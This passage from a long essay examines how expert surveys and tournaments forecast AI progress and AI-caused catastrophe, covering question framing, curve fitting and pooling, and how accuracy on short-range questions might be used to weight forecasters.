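Asking for a year and asking for probabilities produced different forecasts. In 2023, the median respondent asked for a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 20 years away. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the wording alone moved the date from about 2043 to about 2063. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. *How should we analyse survey forecasts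 of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same effect for single occupations. Respondents asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 50% that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, while about 85% of those asked for a year gave an earlier date.

AI Impacts found this effect in its early surveys and kept both wordings so that readers could see it. It combines the answers, which is reasonable when nobody knows which wording is better, but the headline year of 2047 is therefore partly a compromise between two groups who answered differently worded questions.

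An analyst could use seed questions to test whether experts forecast better when asked for years or for probabilities. Half a panel would give years and the other half probabilities, for milestones that AI might reach within months. Individual scores would not matter, since the analyst would be comparing the two question formats. The result would be firm only for short-range forecasts.

### Every task or every occupation

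A larger gap separates forecasts for two descriptions of human-level performance. Some respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence and others about "full automation of labor", which AI Impacts defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation of labor should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, when machines could do every task. But in the 2023 survey, the even-chance date for full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. Among people asked for probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for high-level machine intelligence and 2% for full automation of labor.

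The respondents who considered occupations may have pictured real surgeons and shop assistants, including the parts of their jobs that a list of tasks leaves out. They may also have estimated when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, despite the instructions. Or the respondents who considered tasks may have thought of short, well-defined ones. Whatever the reason, neither date can be treated as what AI researchers believe. Adamczewski finds that the press and other commentators have reported the earlier date far more often, although the survey gave both equal prominence.

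An analyst could expose this contradiction without seed questions by putting both questions to the same person and pointing out the conflict, as Sheldrake and colleagues did with the volcanologists on Montserrat. Finding out which answer is closer to the truth is harder. Paired seeds might help a little. Experts could forecast when AI will match professional translators on a set of test documents, and separately when an agency will be able to run without any translators. If their forecasts on the second kind of question were consistently too late, analysts would have a reason to distrust the later survey date. But a few automated occupations would be weak evidence about the last occupations to be automated, and the "any occupation" date depends on those.

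### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. To combine them, AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski's reanalysis tests both steps on the 2023 data.

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. The authors chose the curve with the smallest squared error in probability, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad near 50% and near 99%. As a result, the curve sometimes matched two answers but not the third. One respondent had put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000. Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that pass through all three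 points, which is clearly better but hardly changed the combined forecast. As with the lognormal curves in the 2013 ice-sheet study, an analyst can spot a bad fit by comparing the curve with the expert's answers, without knowing the true answer.

The pooling rule matters much more. Suppose five researchers give chances of 1%, 1%, 2%, 60% and 90% that some milestone arrives by 2050. Their mean is 31% and their median is 2%. Real opinion is often divided this way. Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near one for full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100. Another common rule, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities than the arithmetic mean does. It combines 0.1% and 10% into 1%, while the arithmetic mean gives about 5%. But many of the fitted curves were practically at 0 or 1, and a single one of these would have moved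 the whole result to 0 or 1.

Adamczewski's preferred analysis takes the median and merges the questions about tasks and occupations. The table gives the years by which each version reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

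The combined version hides a lot of disagreement, even though it seems the most precise. Its 20% chance by 2048 is a median, and a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% while another quarter gave more than 60%. Adamczewski therefore recommends always showing this spread, and reports high confidence in that advice but very low confidence in the choice of the median, which was made mainly for convenience.

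Evidence from smaller panels favours taking the mean of the researchers' probabilities over taking the median. Taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability, so it is similar to the quantile averaging that Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke criticised for producing ranges that are too narrow. Averaging the probabilities is equal weighting, which had good calibration in Cooke's 49 studies. With seed questions, an analyst could score each pooling rule as if it were an expert and keep the best, as analysts already do to choose the cut-off in the classical model. But the choice of rule matters most where opinion splits into two camps, and short-range seed questions on which most researchers agree would barely distinguish the rules.

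### The forecasts against events

Some of the milestones can now serve as seed questions, although nobody intended them to. The table compares the year by which the combined forecast gave each milestone a 50% chance (or, for the 2024 question, the median estimate) with the year AI reached it.

| Milestone | Survey | Forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker good enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 |
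| Simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 |
| A high-school history essay that would earn a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Building a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | By 2026 |
| Downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help | 2023 | By 2028 | By 2026 |
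| Solving a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind | 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

Some of the dates in the last column are matters of judgement. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 but never entered the World Series of Poker. The Putnam date is that of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. The two software tasks have no clear date, but both are almost certainly feasible, because METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The 2023 respondents also gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new one. That forecast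 is harder to score because the result depends on who listens.

The last row is the clearest failure. Todd dates the first solution to September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) explains that Alpöge found it with the company's AI system, Claude. The community that maintains Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, certified the proof the next day. The median researcher had expected to wait about thirty years for a solution, but the first came in less than two. Alpöge guided the early stages, so a strictly worded question about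 unaided AI might exclude his proof. A seed question would have to specify how much human help it allowed.

A miss of 28 years is weaker evidence of bad calibration than its size suggests. If a forecaster gives an event the same chance of happening each year until it happens, a median of thirty years implies a 4% to 5% chance that it happens within the first two. The solution would then have come before the date to which the forecaster gave a 5% chance, which should happen for one in twenty forecasts if they are well calibrated. The Putnam result also came much earlier than expected, but it isn't a fully separate surprise, because the same improvement in mathematical reasoning led to both.

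The table is also biased towards early arrivals, because a milestone forecast for 2050 can only appear in a 2026 list of successes if it came early. It leaves out milestones that came later than forecast. For example, the 2016 respondents gave an even chance that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, but robots were still much slower that year. A fair test would take every milestone in a survey, add up the probabilities that the combined forecast gave to each one arriving by the end of 2026, and compare the total with the number that arrived. If the probabilities for 32 milestones added up to 14 and AI had reached 20, the group would have underestimated progress overall.

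### A score for the group but not for its members

Even a complete tally would only show that the group underestimated the pace of AI progress. Performance weighting requires knowing which members underestimated it less than others, and they probably differed a great deal. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Some of the people who answered Grace's survey in 2024 may well have expected a solution by 2027. If so, their views on extinction would be interesting, but the published results do not identify them.

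AI Impacts publishes its data without names. Anonymity alone does not stop an analyst from weighting respondents, since that only requires knowing which answers came from the same person. But it prevents outsiders from matching respondents across surveys, so a researcher who forecast well in 2016 gets no credit for it in 2024. Todd, by contrast, publishes forecasts under his own name, so readers can hold him to the 7% chance he gave to a comparable result in mathematics by December 2027.

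The bigger obstacle is that each person answered few of the questions. To cover many topics in a short survey, AI Impacts showed most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents. This is a sensible way to learn what a population thinks, since a random tenth of 2,778 people is still a good sample, but it is useless for scoring individuals. If eight milestones have resolved and each went to a random tenth of respondents, the average respondent saw 0.8 of them, and only about 4% saw three or more.

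This is too little data to score anyone's calibration. Suppose a respondent gave 10%, 50% and 90% years for a single milestone that AI has since reached. Those years define four bins, with expected proportions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The classical model's formula gives a calibration score of 0.61 if the true date fell in one of the middle bins and 0.20 if it fell in one of the outer ones. Even the worst possible forecaster would therefore pass a conventional test. The half of the sample asked for probabilities gave no quantiles, so they would need a different score.

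An analyst might instead try to correct the whole group's forecasts by shortening all its timelines in proportion to past errors, but the size of the correction varies widely by milestone. The poker milestone was forecast to take about 3.6 years and took about 3.1, or 86% of the expected time. The figure was about 28% for the Putnam and about 6% for the Millennium Prize question. The 2023 forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence in 24 years, and applying these ratios to it gives dates of about 2044, 2030 and 2025, respectively.

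## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: short-range accuracy against long-range views

The AI Impacts data show roughly how well AI researchers forecast as a group, but not which of them forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute has data on individual accuracy for a smaller group. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people forecast AI systems' test scores about two years ahead and the chance of human extinction by 2100. Some of the short-range questions now have answers, so the institute can check whether people who did well on them hold different long-range views from people who did badly. If the two groups' views don't differ, giving more weight to the better forecasters can't change the combined forecast of catastrophe.

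### Experts, superforecasters and four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Roughly half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar threats. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts reverse the numbers.

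Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Later the organisers merged groups of experts with groups of superforecasters to debate and forecast again. The incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute counts 172 questions, with horizons from 2024 to 2100. *The Returns to Science* counts 59, probably because it treats versions that differ only in their date as one question.

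The questions about 2024 are what Hanea and Nane call domain predictions, the best kind of seed question. The institute did not use them to weight forecasts, but it has the data an analyst would need to try.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

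Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They also found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% therefore partly reflects which people were willing to spend a summer forecasting.

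### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute published its analysis that September and summarised it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY).

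| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

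The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

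However, individual participants could not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

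The institute then compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

### How much the AI questions favour the experts

An analyst who cares only about AI might ignore the climate questions and weight the groups on the four AI outcomes. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 0.002 for the experts and 0.00003 for the superforecasters. If the four outcomes were independent, an analyst who started with equal trust in both groups should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

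That is too generous, for two reasons. The Olympiad question, which asked what year AI would win gold, has an answer only because AI won early. The same bias affected the tally of AI Impacts milestones. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows this bias in data from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 35 events, 1.7% of the sample, had happened before their scheduled resolution date, but including them visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasts looked. Without the Olympiad question, the ratio in favour of the experts falls to 17 to 1.

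The three benchmark results also share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they should count as fewer than three independent seeds. If they are effectively one surprise, the ratio should be about the cube root of 17, or 2.6 to 1.

If the experts' median estimate of extinction from AI gets 2.6 times the weight of the superforecasters', the average is 2.3%. Equal weights give 1.7%, and weights of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour give 3.0%. These averages differ by less than a factor of two because an average of a large and a small probability depends mostly on the large one. The choice of weights would matter much more if the evidence favoured the superforecasters, since weights of 65 to 1 in their favour would give about 0.4%.

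### What a correlation of zero can hide

Taken at face value, the null result means that weighting the participants by accuracy would barely change their combined estimate of risk. For any set of weights,

weighted average = plain average + (covariance of weights and forecasts ÷ average weight)

The covariance measures how far people with high weights also give high forecasts. If accurate people are no more worried than inaccurate ones, it should be close to zero, provided the weights are spread over many people. The classical model often gives nearly all the weight to one or two experts, so the covariance can be large by chance. In a later project with 22 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found that those concerned about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. In a group like that, the combined forecast could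 change by a factor of more than a hundred depending on who happened to score highest on the seed questions.

The data cannot rule out a modest relationship, though. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. If the calculation used only the 110 or so who would remain after the reported dropouts, the figure is about 0.19. Luck in the accuracy scores also weakens any real correlation:

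observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill)

If a quarter of the variation in scores on these 38 questions reflects skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would be halved (the square root of a quarter) and appear as 0.15, which the institute could not reliably distinguish from zero. The quarter is an invented figure, but the real share may well be low. The questions covered only a few subjects, and the participants were all much better than the public, which leaves less variation in skill to measure.

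The zero correlation between accuracy and worry might also combine two opposite relationships that cancel out. On questions where nothing much happened, people who habitually give low probabilities to dramatic events would have scored well, and they probably also give low probabilities to extinction. On the AI questions, people who expected rapid change did better, and they may be more worried about AI. Calculating the correlation separately for each subject would help, but the result for AI would be very noisy because it would rest on four questions whose outcomes share a cause.

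These points matter only if the questions bear on the disagreement, and they seem to do so only partly at best. A commenter on the announcement quotes the tournament's report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. The answers to such questions therefore give little reason to prefer either side, as with the glaciologists who disagreed about ice cliffs. Experts and superforecasters did differ somewhat on the benchmark questions, but a person can expect high test scores in 2024 without believing that AI will kill everyone.

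The null result is therefore good evidence that we can't use these 38 questions to decide whom to believe about extinction. It is much weaker evidence that short-range skill has no bearing on long-range judgement. Testing that would require more questions, about outcomes with more varied causes, on which worried and unworried people expect different answers. Participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts did give lower estimates of risk, but that skill is not the same as accuracy about the world.

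### Forecasts that had twenty-five years to fail

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, and forecasts old enough to check are seldom usable. Open Philanthropy explains that many were too vague to score or concerned quantities that nobody measures reliably any more. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the 2022 tournament, collected some precise ones. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

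Specialists on nuclear proliferation did clearly better than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 across all three horizons (lower is better). On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, so knowing the subject did not help. As the forecast horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

The specialists' advantage over the generalists in forecasting nuclear proliferation was small at five years, with Brier scores of about 0.02 for the specialists and 0.03 for the generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that the advantage grew as the horizon lengthened. For a randomly chosen pair of countries, one that went nuclear and one that did not, the specialists' 25-year forecasts gave the higher probability to the one that did 97% of the time, compared with 89% for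 the generalists' forecasts.

This is about the best evidence available that a short-range test can reveal long-range skill. An analyst who scored both groups after five years would have preferred the specialists on proliferation and treated the groups alike on borders, and the results after twenty years would have supported both judgments. But the evidence compares groups rather than individuals, it covers only two topics, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The 1988 panel had thirteen people, four of them specialists. Participants judged roughly one country a minute, and a scale with steps of ten percentage points led them to answer zero 65% of the time. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and AI has not been slow-moving.

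The 1997 participants also answered a question like the one about AI catastrophe. They estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table gives their average answers.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The specialists have the better record so far, because they gave such an attack lower probabilities and none had occurred by 2022. They also did better on proliferation. Giving their forecasts for 2047 and 2097 more weight because of this record changes almost nothing, since the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who is skilled does not reduce the uncertainty about nuclear war over those periods.

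Checking the answers against one another gives a less neat picture. If the yearly risk is constant and each year is independent, the chance of at least one event in T years is

1 − (1 − yearly risk)ᵀ

If the risk is constant, an 11% chance over 25 years implies about 37% over a century, close to the specialists' 40%. The others' 18% implies about 55%, well above the 42% they gave. Someone who trusted only the 25-year forecasts would conclude that the groups still disagreed about the century. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages and the risk may not be constant. The same check would work on forecasts of AI catastrophe, and it needs no seed questions.

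The good record on nuclear war also depends on no attack having occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a nuclear attack between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, reversing the ranking. Until a catastrophe happens, whoever gives it the lowest probability has the best score. Short-range questions about AI disasters would have the same defect if used as seeds, because each uneventful year would reward the least worried forecasters, whether or not they were right about the long run. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such events. It penalizes a forecaster far more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens, but it does not help until such an event occurs.

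### A million questions about the near future

In October 2026, PNAS published a much larger study by a team at Tel Aviv University led by Michael Gilead. Blizovsky (2026) reports in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan* that the team analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a chance of about 70%. The forecasts covered twelve subjects over a decade, with horizons from hours to years. The team reports in the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

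The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious and highlights systematic errors in some important areas. According to Blizovsky, the forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

Good calibration overall can hide errors like these. Suppose a market gives a 20% chance to each of 100 technological developments and 100 election results, and that 10 of the developments and 30 of the election results happen. The market predicted the total of 40 correctly, but it predicted twice as many technological developments as happened. In the 2022 tournament, errors about AI and climate technology similarly ran in opposite directions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) also finds that the calibration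 of prices on Kalshi and Polymarket depends on the subject and on how far off the event is. Prices on political events are often too close to 50%.

The overestimates for technology need not conflict with the tournament participants' underestimates of AI, since technology covers much more than AI benchmarks. Together, the two findings suggest that an analyst should not correct all AI forecasts upwards based on a few benchmark results.

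The study's main lesson for an AI elicitation is that crowds can forecast well on average without anyone testing their members first. It does not show which members were accurate. Its longest horizons are a matter of years, so it provides little evidence on whether accuracy over one year predicts accuracy over fifty. It also could not include extinction, and a market that is right about ordinary events given a 1% chance may still be badly wrong about an unprecedented one.

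### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when the forecasts will be about eight years old. The institute plans to test whether people who were accurate over that period hold different views on extinction. It also plans to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would give individual forecasters the kind of record that Tetlock could build only for groups.

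Several of the questions concern AI's effects as well as its abilities. They cover US spending on computer research and development, the share of people in rich countries in the labour force, and the share of the US economy from software and information services. Another is about the date of the first publicly known advanced AI. The economic questions are more closely related to transformative AI than a benchmark score is, but simple forecasting rules have been hard to beat on slow-moving quantities like these.

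Question 51 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so a yes would be much stronger evidence about which group forecast better. The result also depends on Bostrom's opinion of what counts as artificial general intelligence.

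Other 2030 questions cover global temperature, the cost of clean hydrogen, carbon capture, solar and wind power, deadly public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons. The institute will see more varied surprises in these questions than in the first 38, so it will be able to measure general forecasting skill better. But if the AI Futures Project is right that AI could automate most AI research in 2027, the results will arrive three years too late to help people decide whose warnings to take seriously.

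## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: questions that resolve every few months

The Forecasting Research Institute does not have to wait until 2030 for results from its newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel began in June 2025, and some of its questions had answers by the end of that year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years. Unlike AI Impacts' surveys, which spread many questions thinly over thousands of people, the panel involves a few hundred experts answering a few questions at a time. The institute records each person's answers, so it could score them individually.

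### The panel and its questions

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one round: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three rounds.

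The people who joined differed somewhat from those the institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the main results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for differences within a group, such as those between lab employees who accepted and lab employees who declined.

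Each round has five or six questions, some asking for the probability of an event and others for a quantity, usually as 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Panellists often forecast a quantity for several dates, so the same person gives a forecast for next year and one for 2030 or 2040. The Great Lakes study used the same arrangement for fish catches.

The panel has also answered the kind of target question that calibration is meant to help with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round, from May and June 2026, in which experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

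### A record for each panellist

The panel completed nine rounds in its first year, with about fifty questions in total. Even if only a third of them resolve within two years, each regular panellist will have answered more seed questions than most experts in Cooke's studies. The panellists also disagree enough that weighting them differently could change the combined forecast. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 51% of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest from the width of each expert's own range.

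The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test whether panellists who are more accurate in the short run make particular long-run forecasts, and suggests that policymakers might rely on the most accurate panellists. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, its report on the fourth round, describes plans to identify the most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe. The institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for panellists yet, or to have weighted anyone by them. Its summaries of the eighth and ninth rounds still give medians and averages for whole groups.

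Murphy and colleagues ran one related check on the public sample, many of whose members had taken part in the institute's earlier studies. They compared people who had forecast well in those studies with people who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected faster AI progress than the other, which resembles the null result from the 2022 tournament.

The panel's choice of quantiles makes its questions weaker as seeds. Cooke's formula still works, with four bins of 25% each, but it treats a result just above an expert's 75% quantile the same as one far above it. If an expert answers three questions and all three true values land in the top bin, the calibration score is 0.04, compared with about 0.0004 under Cooke's usual 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The panel therefore needs more questions to identify an overconfident expert, and its questions don't measure how well anyone judges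 a one-in-twenty chance.

Panellists also skip rounds. Expert completions fell by 23% between the first round and the second, then by another 4%. An analyst would have to compare panellists only on questions they had both answered, because someone who missed a round full of surprises would otherwise look better than someone who answered it.

### How early questions have turned out

Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his October 2026 article compares several of the panel's forecasts with what happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's. FrontierMath contains problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains hard programming tasks. The METR figure is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

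| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
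| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

Only the last question has reached its date. A record score on a benchmark cannot fall, so an early check can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. Todd also chose which questions to discuss, in an article arguing that almost everyone underestimated AI. But he includes a forecast that may prove too high, his own median of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026.

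By his count, the results fell within his ranges for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were far too low. This record is better than it sounds if the ranges ran from his 25% to his 75% quantile, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect to miss half of them. If the three results inside his ranges end up split two and one around his medians, his calibration score would be about 0.35, although both misses were on benchmarks and probably had the same cause.

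The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less clear than it looks in the table. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, while the institute gives 33%. A commenter on the institute's post points out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved five. If Todd's figure refers to a set of the same size, it corresponds to eight solved problems. The median expert's forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was too low by either figure, but a difference of a few problems could change which bin an expert's result falls in. The problems also change every quarter.

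Forecasters in another survey predicted FrontierMath well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, had expected 32% at the end of 2026. The two surveys may have differed in which results they counted, but a question that some forecasters get right and others get badly wrong is a useful seed question.

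The panel's forecast for AI-assisted work may have been too low because the question gave an inaccurate baseline. Panellists saw a baseline of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early version of a study. Murphy and colleagues report that a later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who answered 4% were predicting that the share would double. If 5.7% belongs to the same series as the later estimate, the share actually rose by about 40%, so these panellists overestimated its growth even though their answer was too low.

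Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. Questions that nearly everyone gets right do little to separate experts. They become more useful alongside the benchmark questions, because some people who foresaw the test scores may also have expected rapid economic change. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, warns that the people with the best records on AI earned their reputations by predicting technical progress. Nardo finds that *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Catastrophe depends partly on how governments behave, so a panellist's weight for a question about it should not rest on benchmark questions alone.

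### What panellists changed their minds about

The eighth round, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. It asked how important AI will be in 2040 on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, and the rise of humans is at level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Some participants' answers changed much more than these averages, with 15% moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one.

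Level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, and Murphy and colleagues give the Industrial Revolution as an example, so level 9 or above is close to the definition of transformative AI. Experts gave it a 32% chance in the first round and 35% in the eighth, though the two groups were not exactly the same people. Between those rounds, AI beat several of the panel's benchmark forecasts. Perhaps the experts had not absorbed the news, or perhaps they think benchmarks are weak evidence about AI's effect on society. The second explanation would weaken the case for using benchmarks as seeds. The institute could check whether the panellists with the largest errors on benchmarks also revised their long-range forecasts the most.

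The same round asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists and, if so, an even chance that this happens by 2050. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century moves the date for an even chance from the headline year of 2050 to about 2057, if we interpolate between the experts' median and their 75% quantile of 2065. The post gives no earlier AGI forecasts for comparison, so it shows that experts revised AI's expected importance but not whether they revised their AGI timelines.

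### Three scenarios for 2030

The question that drew the most criticism described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute reported these percentages as the chances the average expert gave to each scenario.

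An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects 55% of voters to choose a candidate may be almost certain that the candidate will win. In general,

expected vote share = P(rapid) × (share who choose "rapid" if progress is rapid) + P(not rapid) × (share who choose it anyway)

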